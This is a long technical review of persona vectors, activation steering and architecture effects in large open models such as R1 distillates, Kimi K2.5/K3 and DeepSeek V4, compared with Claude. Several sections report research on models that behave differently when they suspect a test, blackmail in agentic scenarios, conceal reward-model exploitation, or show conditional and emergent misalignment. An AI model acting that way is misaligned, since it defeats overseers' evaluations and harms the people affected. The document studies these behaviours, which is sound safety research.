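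| Model | Persona projections | Most common labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The projections beat the fixed list of common labels in only two of the four models, and only slightly. A paragraph can involve solving and checking at once, so giving it a single label probably understates the agreement. The agreement for Qwen2.5 is no better than chance, which may be because of the layer used. The researchers list layer 0 for that model, and activations this early mostly reflect the current word.

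### Persona directions against random directions

Herrmann and colleagues also used the projections to predict whether the model's final answer was correct. The eight persona directions did not clearly predict this better than eight random directions, used as a control. The persona vectors overlap so much that their participation ratio is only 1.9 to 3.7, so together they describe little more than a few arbitrary directions would. Any study that uses persona projections to predict behaviour in a large model needs this control, because a good prediction alone doesn't show that the persona matters.

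In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the strongest single predictor was the monitor projection at the last token. High values went with wrong answers, which might mean that the model was still uncertain. A more mundane explanation may be that some traces reached the token limit and stopped mid-reasoning, with the monitor still active and no answer to mark as correct. This fits the finding that last-token projections were important in all three reasoning models but not in Qwen2.5, which doesn't produce long traces and so would rarely reach the limit.

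The researchers then turned the five most predictive features for each model into steering rules, such as adding the interpreter vector in the first paragraph. They tested the rules on 504 new questions.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |
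| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |

Three models improved, but only by about 4, 11 and 22 questions, and the paper reports no significance tests. Phi-4-reasoning answered about 73 fewer questions correctly, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers had chosen its layer and steering strength using a mostly different set of personas, and the strength was the highest they tried, so the steering may have been too strong. They compared steered responses only with unsteered ones, so random vectors might have produced similar gains.

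The clearest effect is in a single example, where the R1 distillate committed to a solution and stopped reasoning when it was steered towards the arbiter persona in the fourth paragraph of its reasoning trace. Steering partway through a trace can evidently change what a model does next, but this study gives no reliable way to make the change an improvement.

### An R1 distillate is not a small R1

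DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and its other R1 distillates by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written, though their names could be taken to mean smaller versions of R1. The distillates are dense models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion. Each has the pre-training, layers and activation space of the Qwen or Llama model it was made from. The distillates learned to write reasoning traces like R1's without the reinforcement learning that produced this style in R1.

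*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 distillate made from it and traced words of hesitation to 2.4% of the features that described the change. Removing these features shortened the responses, often without affecting accuracy. A distillate's hesitant, self-questioning voice may therefore be partly a style copied from R1, and a persona vector extracted from its traces could capture that style.

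Researchers often use distillates to draw conclusions about R1. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) aims to characterise how DeepSeek-R1 thinks, but analyses the 14B Qwen and 8B Llama distillates. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used a 7B distillate to compare responses with and without a trace. The model used a few strongly active features with a trace, whatever the difficulty of the problem, while its activity without one was more diffuse and varied with the problem. These are useful findings about small dense models, but whether they hold in R1 depends on how much of R1's internal organisation a distillate can pick up from R1's text, which no one seems to have measured.

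### Steering the full R1

Goodfire did the main activation work on the full R1, training two autoencoders, one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The release page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, also offers databases of the text that activates each feature most strongly, so researchers who can't run R1 can still search for features related to characters.

Goodfire found that steering R1 from the first token of its trace didn't work, and had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suspects that the phrase was so common in training that R1 treats it as part of the prompt. Persona researchers usually steer from the first token, which alone could weaken their results.

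The opening also contains tokens with unusually large activations. A token whose activation is a hundred times the normal size counts as much in an average as a hundred ordinary tokens. Nearly every trace has the same opening, so much of this effect would cancel when researchers subtract one persona's mean from another's, but leaving out the opening is safer.

R1 also responded unusually to strong steering. Steering a feature too strongly usually makes a model fixate on it and then lose coherence. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour first, and became incoherent only when Goodfire steered harder still. Goodfire tentatively suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to notice and correct its own confusion. It describes these as early experiments and hasn't investigated how common the effect is.

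If other reasoning models behave this way, Zeng and colleagues' labels could be wrong for some traits. They calculated each trait's gain only from its scores at zero and the highest strength. A trait that rose by 30 points at moderate strength and fell back at the highest would count as intractable. They also tested four strengths in between, so their data could show whether this happened in gpt-oss-20b.

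### Several voices in one trace

Goodfire's features concern things like backtracking and arithmetic. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) study something closer to personas in the full R1, though mainly by analyzing the text it generates. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they argue that reasoning models solve problems partly by simulating a discussion between characters with different personalities and expertise.

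R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its chat counterpart of the same size, each attempted 8,262 problems, and a judge model checked their reasoning for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to pose a question and answer it, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. Such behaviour was rare in ordinary chat models from 8 to 671 billion parameters, so it seems to depend on reasoning training rather than size.

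The judge also divided each trace into voices and rated their personalities. In one of R1's creative-writing traces it found seven voices, including one that proposed bold wording and another that objected whenever the wording added a new idea. V3's response to the same task had a single voice. In general, R1's voices differed from one another more than V3's did in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness.

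Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well (a correlation of 0.86) and assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers, but only 69% when there were four. Because debates have several speakers, the test doesn't show that the judge would find only one voice in the notes of a person working alone, who may also write "wait, that can't be right".

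To study activations, Kim and colleagues switched to the 8B Llama distillate. They steered a feature that responds to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Steering raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% and activated a wider range of personality-related features during the reasoning traces. This is evidence that the conversational style helps a small distillate reason. The evidence about the full R1 still comes only from its text, although researchers could use Goodfire's autoencoders to look for the same pattern in its activations.

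If a trace contains several voices, even an average over the trace alone can mislead. Suppose half the tokens come from a critic with a projection of −2 on an "agreeable" vector and half from an enthusiast with a projection of 2. The mean is 0, the same as for a trace in one neutral voice. Researchers would need to report the spread as well as the mean, or divide the trace by voice before averaging.

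Repetition also skews a token average, because a voice that repeats a point counts for more than one that makes it once. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1's traces are long because the model keeps returning to its earlier understanding of a problem, which the paper calls rumination.

A model can also name a persona explicitly in its trace. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined traces from o3-mini, a closed model. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After OpenAI rewarded it for giving incorrect advice, it sometimes mentioned another persona instead, such as a "bad boy". Researchers can compare such text between open and closed models, but only where the developer lets them read the full trace.

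### Thinking on and thinking off

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a reasoning trace is to run the same model with and without one, which Qwen3 models allow. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking block, and the model then answers directly.

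Turning thinking off may not stop all reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep thinking when told not to, tests six settings. In one, thinking is off but the prompt asks the model to think step by step, so the reasoning reappears in the ordinary answer. In the strictest setting, the researchers write the opening words of the answer. Persona researchers should therefore check that answers produced with thinking off don't contain a reasoning trace.

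Thinking affects how the Assistant behaves. In an example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a user asks Qwen3-4B for a reckless trading plan that ignores all risk. The model declines when thinking is off, but starts working out how to help when thinking is on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* similarly found that the full R1 is more likely than V3 to produce harmful information.

Thinking seems to have a smaller effect on how models play a particular person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models imitate individual survey respondents. Thinking changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, though in Gemma 4 it brought the spread of answers closer to the spread among real people. It also made Qwen 3 about 21 times slower. *PerSo* (2026) tested how well Qwen3.5 models understand people in conversations about persuasion. In the 397-billion-parameter version, thinking raised accuracy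 on emotions from 41.0% to 48.8% but slightly lowered it on intentions. If thinking changes how a model interprets a scene, it may also change how the model plays its character, though recognising an emotion and expressing a character are different tasks.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), training on reasoning traces reduced misbehaviour in a large model but not in a smaller one. The paper studied models that seem well behaved after training but misbehave when they see the system prompt used in training. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses that included reasoning, misbehaviour under that prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. In Qwen3-32B it was 17.0%, about the same as without reasoning. Size may not be the cause, because DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the training responses for both models, so only it learned from its own writing. Still, a researcher who had tested only the 32B model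 would have concluded that reasoning data doesn't help.

No one appears to have published persona vectors for a large model with thinking both on and off. Qwen3-235B would suit such a study, and a useful version could replay finished text:

1. Have the model answer in character with thinking on, and record the average activation over the answer.
2. Replay exactly the same answer with an empty thinking block in place of the trace.
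3. Have the model answer the same prompts with thinking off, and record those answers too.

The words are identical in steps 1 and 2, so any difference in projection comes from the trace's presence in the context. Neither step 2 nor step 3 has a trace, so the difference between them comes from the words. If the first difference were small, researchers could leave out the trace when they measure the persona in an answer, although the model would still have to write the trace. If the first difference were large, an axis extracted with thinking off would be a poor guide to the same model with thinking on, and an even worse guide to a closed model that always reasons.

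## Kimi K2.5: whether steering recipes from Claude carry over

Persona findings from open models apply to closed ones only if the same procedure has roughly the same effect in both. Outsiders can rarely check this. However, Anthropic describes some of its steering experiments in the system cards for new Claude models, and anyone with enough hardware can try the same experiments on an open model.

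*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested nine ways of steering evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Four came from Claude's cards, and only one of those worked on Kimi. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to directly testing a trillion-parameter open model as a stand-in for a closed one.

Researchers build evaluation-awareness vectors from contrasting texts, as they do persona vectors, although evaluation awareness is a belief about the situation rather than a character. If contrasts that work in Claude fail in Kimi, contrasts between characters could fail there too.

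### The contrasts in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 with sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations and with vectors from contrasting statements, such as ones calling a scenario fictional or real. The steered model mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

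*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 away from "testing" in nine alignment evaluations. Anthropic took the difference at every layer between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing and those on a matched control prompt, then steered every layer at once. Six of the evaluations showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering, so there was little to reduce. In the other three, awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

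Anthropic may also have tried contrasts that it didn't publish. Recipes published in a system card have probably already worked on Claude, so a lower success rate on another model is not surprising.

### Nine contrasts on Kimi K2.5

The workshop paper first surveyed open models on scenarios where an AI agent could do something harmful. Most models almost never mentioned being tested. Kimi K2.5 showed the most awareness of being tested, which made it a sensible choice for steering, since steering can't reduce awareness much in a model that hardly shows any.

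Only one of the four contrasts from Claude, fiction against reality, carried over to Kimi. Steering with it changed both the model's evaluation awareness and how harmful its behaviour was. The paper also introduced an "eval-awareness nudge" contrast, which moved awareness both up and down, while harm fell at every steering strength. The paper suggests that this contrast captures the model's tendency to mention a test, not harmfulness.

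That is a reasonable interpretation, because pushing a model in opposite directions along a "harmfulness" vector should have opposite effects on harm. But steering could also have reduced harm by disturbing the model, because blackmail takes several steps and a slightly confused model may be less likely to complete them.

According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, a large open model from Z.ai, using a blackmail scenario. As controls, they used pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluations, including one pair about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually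 led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led GLM-5 to say that it was in an evaluation and to refrain from blackmail.

If Kimi responds in the same way, a change in harm after steering with the fiction vector is weak evidence of what that vector represents. Persona researchers at this scale would need several unrelated contrasts as controls, like the noun vectors that Lederman and Mahowald used on Llama 405B. A single random vector may not be enough, because the model could be more sensitive to directions derived from real sentences.

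### When one direction carries two things

The contrast between fiction and reality may be the one closest to a persona. A model that believes a scene is fictional may treat its own role as a character's, and in a thriller that role could include blackmail. If so, the fiction vector would overlap with the Assistant Axis. Researchers could check this by extracting both from Kimi K2.5 and measuring their cosine similarity.

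Steering could also change harmful behaviour indirectly, by changing the model's awareness that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, removing that suspicion will make it behave worse, even if the steering vector has nothing to do with harm. Both explanations could also account for the rise in misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5, so the link between awareness and harm in Kimi may be a similarity to Claude rather than a failure of the recipe to carry over.

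The workshop paper tried to separate belief from action in a model trained to behave differently when it detects a test. It split the usual steering direction into a context part, for recognising the situation, and a behaviour part, for choosing what to do. Steering along a context direction made the model act more as it would in a test, but it didn't mention tests correspondingly more often. When the model did say it suspected a test, saying so reinforced the change in behaviour. A persona direction might divide similarly, since recognising that a prompt asks for a villain is different from acting like one.

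The belief that it is being tested may itself have more than one part. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found two kinds of suspicion in reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. In some traces, the model thought the user was testing whether it could follow instructions, and in others, whether it would stay within its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about following instructions. A vector for "being tested" could combine both kinds of suspicion.

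A steering contrast can affect a model's behaviour even when the prompts don't mention behaviour. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an automated grader or a human would evaluate the work. Steering towards the automated grader made behaviour worse in scenarios that included corporate espionage.

Researchers can try to remove an unwanted part of a vector. Suppose a "trickster" vector t and a "harmfulness" vector u both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the shared part gives

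t′ = t − (t · u)u

With t = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), t′ is (0.64, −0.48). It has no projection on u, but its projection on t has fallen from 1 to 0.64, so the push towards the trickster is 36% weaker at the same α. Removing the projection on u also doesn't guarantee a harmless trickster, because a model that plays one convincingly may do harm.

### Why three of the contrasts may have failed

Extracting vectors from a model this large is probably feasible. *Kimi-K2.6-control-vectors*, a hobbyist release by gghfez, contains vectors for the closely related Kimi K2.6, including one for optimism against nihilism, with sample stories written with reasoning turned off. Two other trait pairs failed gghfez's tests. The release is not good evidence of how well steering works.

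Training is a more likely explanation. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that some of its artificial test scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled ones used in training. On those scenarios, the rate at which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during post-training. Claude may therefore have learned a representation of "test" from Anthropic's scenarios, and Moonshot would have had no reason to reproduce those scenarios. Even if Kimi had learned from Claude's answers, as Mowshowitz suspects K3 did, it could have learned to make similar remarks about tests without developing the same internal direction.

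*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model with published training checkpoints, at four stages of training. In the base models, the layers that responded most were scattered. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, fewer layers responded, and these stayed much the same through later training. Two laboratories with different fine-tuning data could easily end up with different directions at different depths.

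The prompts may also suit Claude better than Kimi. A contrast between two sentences captures everything that differs between them, including wording that matters to only one of the models. The workshop paper's survey suggests that wording matters a great deal, since removing instructions to reflect on their own situation from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Using many pairs with varied wording would help, because accidental differences tend to cancel. Using 270 pairs, as in the grader experiment, would reduce independent errors by a factor of about 16 (the square root of 270). Researchers could also try the contrasts in Chinese, since the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B differs considerably between Chinese and English.

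The choice of layer is another possibility. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) added a test-against-deployment vector at one layer in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could read the difference from the models' activations, but steering barely changed their behaviour. The models' score for telling tests from real use moved by at most 0.017, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) studied 11 open models and found that the depth at which they represent evaluation awareness changes with model size. A layer that works in one model may therefore be wrong for a larger model of the same family, let alone for Kimi.

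Steering every layer avoids that choice but makes it hard to carry a steering strength over from Claude to Kimi. For Opus 4.6, a strength of 1.0 corresponded to the average length of an activation at the middle layer, and 0.1 generally kept the text coherent. On that scale, adding a vector of strength 0.1 at each of Kimi K2.5's 61 layers would total 6.1 activation lengths if all the vectors pointed the same way, but only about 0.8 if they were at right angles to one another. Because the total depends on the number of layers and how closely the vectors align, a strength of 0.1 may steer the two models by very different amounts.

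Finally, steering may have sent Kimi's tokens to different experts. The same kind of rerouting made steering much less effective in Mixtral. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture, so it is unclear whether Claude has the same problem.

A bad choice of layer or rerouting between experts would probably weaken most contrasts in the same model, yet the fiction contrast and the nudge both affected Kimi. Training and wording are therefore somewhat more likely explanations, although the best layer can differ from one idea to another. Researchers could test the training explanation by running the same contrasts on the Kimi K2 base model, K2 Instruct and K2.5, and the wording explanation by having Kimi write dozens of paraphrases of each contrast. To test the routing explanation, they would need to force the steered model to use the same experts it uses without steering.

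It would also help to know in advance what successful steering looks like. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, then suppressed the habit by steering. According to *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, the model was Llama Nemotron 49B. Because the researchers had trained in the difference, they could recognise success from the code alone. Before trying a steering recipe on Kimi, researchers could usefully test it on a similar model with two known personas.

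### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's newer way of reading activations also covers both Claude and open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate:

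score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h is the true activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the mean activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average error is 10 using the mean and 3 using the reconstruction, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Persona researchers could use these descriptions without choosing a trait in advance. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Anthropic then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

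In a test closer to a hidden persona, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. Reward models are the systems that score answers during training. Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause of the model's behavior without access to its training data. The most revealing descriptions often came from the token that opens the Assistant's turn, which a persona study would miss if it averaged only over response tokens. Descriptions from an autoencoder at a later layer covered individual biases but not the general motive.

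The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For instance, the verbalizer may name a king who does not appear in a text about his dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

A contrast that doesn't change what Kimi writes could still change what it represents, and an autoencoder might detect this. In Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated evaluation awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations.

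Anthropic released trained autoencoders for several open models. It reports that the score of the Gemma 3 27B autoencoder rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in 1.5 days of training on two nodes with eight H100 GPUs each. This is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,580 at the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on a Qwen model by adding vectors for 58 known concepts to its activations and checking whether the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned them. It dropped xylophones because that vector failed to make Qwen talk about them. The same test with a pirate vector would show whether an autoencoder can recognise a persona at all.

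No one appears to have published such an autoencoder for Kimi. Kimi K2.5 does only slightly more arithmetic per token than Gemma 3 27B, but its autoencoder would need far more memory. The verbalizer is a full copy of the model, and a reconstructor for a layer two-thirds of the way through would be two-thirds of another copy. Together they would have about 1.7 trillion parameters, and training would need extra memory on top of that. Reading activations would also be slow, because each one requires generating around 500 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, describing 50 tokens from each of 1,500 responses would take more than ten hours, compared with 7.5 minutes to generate the responses without traces.

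Another problem with comparing descriptions from Claude and an open model is that Anthropic first trains the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which it acknowledges introduces unknown biases. If the descriptions of two Assistants sounded alike, part of the resemblance could come from those summaries. The later training also differed, with chat data making up half of the text for the open models but only a small share for the Claude models.

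### Methods tried on both sides

| Method | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness contrasts | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1T), GLM-5 |
| Injection of concept vectors | Claude Opus 4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3-235B |
| Sparse autoencoders | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 (671B), Kimi K2 Thinking (about 1T) |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Gemma 3 27B, a Qwen model |

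All the closed models in the table are versions of Claude. The agreement between GPT and Qwen models after training on insecure code concerns only their behaviour. Most of the methods also used different prompts, layers and judges for the closed and open models, so a difference in results could come from the procedure as easily as from the model. Anthropic could run a much cleaner comparison than anyone outside the company, because it has Claude's weights and can download Kimi's.

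## Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4: designs that change the residual stream

Kimi K2.5 has an ordinary residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The persona-vector recipe, steering and activation capping all assume this design. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, both released in 2026, no longer use a plain running sum. To apply the recipe to these models, a researcher first has to decide which numbers count as "the activation".

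### What a plain sum guarantees

In a plain model, the input to a layer is the token's embedding (its starting vector, v₀) plus the outputs of all earlier layers:

h = v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …

Every output has a weight of 1 in the sum. If a researcher adds a vector after layer 10, it is present at full strength in the input of every later layer. A later layer can write something that cancels it, but the sum itself never weakens it.

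The sum's norm also tends to grow with depth, so late layers have to produce large outputs to have any influence. *Attention Residuals* (2026), from Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, proposes a remedy, and Moonshot built K3 on it.

### How Kimi K3 weights its earlier layers

Attention Residuals replace the sum with a weighted average. For each token, the model computes a layer's input as follows:

1. Collect the embedding and the outputs of the earlier layers. These are the sources.
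2. Rescale a copy of each source to a standard size, so that a source doesn't get a high score just because it is large.
3. Take the dot product of each copy with w, a vector that the layer learned in training. This gives each source a score, s.
4. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
5. Average the original sources with these weights.

In symbols, with n(v) for the rescaled copy:

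s_i = w · n(v_i)

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

h = Σ a_i v_i

The vector w is the same for every token, but the sources differ between tokens, so the weights do too.

Keeping every layer's output would take a lot of memory in a large model, so K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*. Within a block, the model adds outputs in the ordinary way. The sources for each average are the embedding, the sums of the finished blocks and the unfinished sum of the current block, at most nine in all. K3 computes a new average twice per layer, before attention and before the experts.

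In the Kimi Team's tests, models with 194 to 528 million active parameters that used the block design reached the same prediction error as plain models trained with about 1.25 times as much compute. At 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, a model with the design matched or beat a plain version on all 15 benchmarks. These results give developers a good reason to keep the design. In a small test model, each layer gave most weight to the most recent source, but the embedding kept some weight throughout, and a few layers drew heavily on much earlier layers.

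### The same push in two designs

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 2 at layer 10, first in a plain model and then in one with Attention Residuals. In the second model, layer 20 weights the source containing layer 10 at 0.4, and layer 60 weights it at only 0.05. The numbers are made up but follow the pattern described above.

| Model and layer | Weight | Push that arrives | Length of the layer's input | Push as a share of the input |
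|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, layer 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Plain, layer 60 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Attention Residuals, layer 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 20% |
| Attention Residuals, layer 60 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5% |

Layers rescale their input before using it, so the last column matters most. The push is equally strong in both models at layer 20, but at layer 60 it is only a quarter as strong in the second model. No single steering strength makes the two models equivalent, because multiplying it by four to correct layer 60 would also raise the share at layer 20 to 80%, which would probably ruin the text.

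Steering can also change the weights. Suppose a layer averages two sources equally, and their projections on the persona vector are 0 and 4, so its input has a projection of 2. Adding 2 to the first source should raise this to 3. If the addition also raises that source's score by 1, its weight goes from 0.5 to 0.73 and the input reaches only 2.54. If the addition lowers the score by 1, the input reaches 3.46. The general rule, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* derives, is that a small change dv to one source changes the layer's input by

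a dv + a (v − h) ds

where a is the source's weight, v the source, h the layer's input and ds the change in the source's score. The first term is the intended push and the second comes from the reweighting.

A layer's position within its block could also matter. K3 has 93 layers in eight blocks, so each block should have about 12. A vector added at layer 11 would join a block that is about to end, whereas one added at layer 13 would stay in the newest source for about eleven more layers. If K3 favours recent sources as the small test model did, the effect of steering at layer 13 could last much longer.

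The Kimi Team measured prediction error and test scores, not steering, so these effects are inferred from the design and not observed in K3. Researchers could run a first test with little compute on the small models released with *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, which should include a plain one with 0.5 billion parameters. Models this small would play characters badly, but researchers could still measure how far through the layers an added vector persists.

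### Where to read and steer in Kimi K3

The weighted average that enters a layer is the closest equivalent of the residual stream. Researchers could average it over response tokens and subtract the means as usual. Steering would work differently, though, because K3 does not carry the weighted average forward. It adds only the layer's output to the block's sum, then computes a new weighted average for the next step. A vector added to the input of layer 10 would therefore reach later layers only through its effect on layer 10's output.

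An ordinary hook might instead save the unfinished sum of layer outputs in the current block. In the Kimi Team's sample code, each layer passes the next one the finished blocks and this sum, which restarts in every block. If the first block has 12 layers, the sum contains 12 layers' outputs after layer 12 but only one layer's output after layer 13. A researcher comparing layers to find the best place to measure a persona would see jumps that have nothing to do with the persona.

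The simplest way to imitate ordinary steering is probably to add the vector to the average before every step from layer 10 onwards. Each of these layers then receives the same added vector, as in a plain model, and the stored sources change only through the layers' outputs. Researchers would still need to scale the vector relative to the typical norm of each layer's input. Activation capping needs less adjustment because it already corrects each layer in a range separately.

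Researchers who prefer to change the sources themselves can check in advance how much the vector would disturb the weights. K3 has 186 learned scoring vectors, so the scores depend on at most 186 directions and on the length of each source. Removing those directions from a random vector of 7,168 numbers would reduce its squared length by about 2.6%. A persona vector could lose more, and what remains would still change the scores slightly by changing the source's length.

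### Attention and experts in Kimi K3

Kimi Delta Attention, K3's other main change, affects how information moves between tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers that use it and 24 that use a more conventional form of attention. In the 69 layers, each attention head keeps one 128 × 128 matrix instead of a separate record for each earlier token (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*).

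Every token still has its own activation at every layer, so researchers can still measure persona vectors. But they can't edit one earlier token's contribution afterward, because the matrix merges it with all the others. For example, to test whether K3 gets its pirate voice from the word "pirate" in the system prompt, they would have to change the activation when the model first processes that word, then rerun the rest of the text.

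Each K3 layer has 896 routed experts and uses 16 of them for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, these experts work with vectors of 3,584 numbers, half the model's width, and the model expands their combined output back to 7,168. The shared experts use the full width. A persona vector from the main stream is too long for the routed experts' smaller space, so researchers should read their combined output after the expansion.

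This compression could also weaken steering. A map from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 discards at least half of the possible directions, and any part of a steering vector that lies in those directions can't reach that layer's routed experts, though it can still reach the shared experts and attention. Different layers may well discard different directions, so the loss could vary with depth.

### Four streams in DeepSeek V4

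DeepSeek V4 keeps a running state but divides it into several streams. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4*, confirms that it uses a form of hyper-connections, which Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, developed at DeepSeek. V4-Pro and V4-Flash both have four streams, as Raschka notes. The update for one token is

X′ = BX + C F(AX)

X is a table with four rows, one for each stream. A holds four weights that combine the streams into a single input. F is the attention or expert step, which works on that input at the model's usual width. C holds four weights that distribute the output over the streams, and B is a four-by-four table that mixes the streams. A, B and C all depend partly on the token.

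DeepSeek requires B to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. It did this to keep training stable, but the constraint also helps with measuring a persona. Because the columns of B sum to 1, mixing never changes the sum of the streams. In a simplified case with two streams, suppose B keeps 90% of each stream and moves 10% to the other. If their projections on a persona vector are 4 and 0, mixing changes them to 3.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 4. The sum therefore behaves much like an ordinary residual stream. Each layer multiplies its output by the total of the four weights in C and adds the result to the sum.

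If a researcher steers the model by adding 2 to both streams, they become 6 and 2, and mixing gives 5.6 and 2.4, each exactly 2 higher than without steering. Because each row sums to 1, a vector added equally to all four streams passes through the mixing unchanged.

The steering vector reaches a later layer multiplied by the sum of the weights in A, which can be more or less than 1. Those weights also multiply everything else in the input, so once the layer rescales its input, the vector has about as much effect as it would if added to a weighted average of the streams. In theory, then, steering V4 needs a smaller adjustment than steering K3.

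### Which stream holds the persona

Researchers could take a persona vector from a single stream, from the sum or average of all four, or from AX, the combination that a layer receives. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for choosing between these options in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* They recorded the internal states of V4-Flash on 512 passages of web text to measure how the model uses its streams, but they did not study characters or try steering.

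A typical step mainly uses about two of the four streams. Zhao and colleagues calculated this with the same kind of formula as the participation ratio, and found an average of 2.0 streams for reading and 1.8 for writing.

The streams that layers read most change with depth. In the first 22 of the model's 43 layers, stream 0 or 1 had the largest reading weight at 32 of 44 steps. In the remaining 21 layers, stream 2 or 3 had the largest weight at 36 of 42 steps. The change happens near the middle of the network, where Lu and colleagues took most of their persona measurements. A vector taken from stream 0 there would describe a stream that most later layers hardly read.

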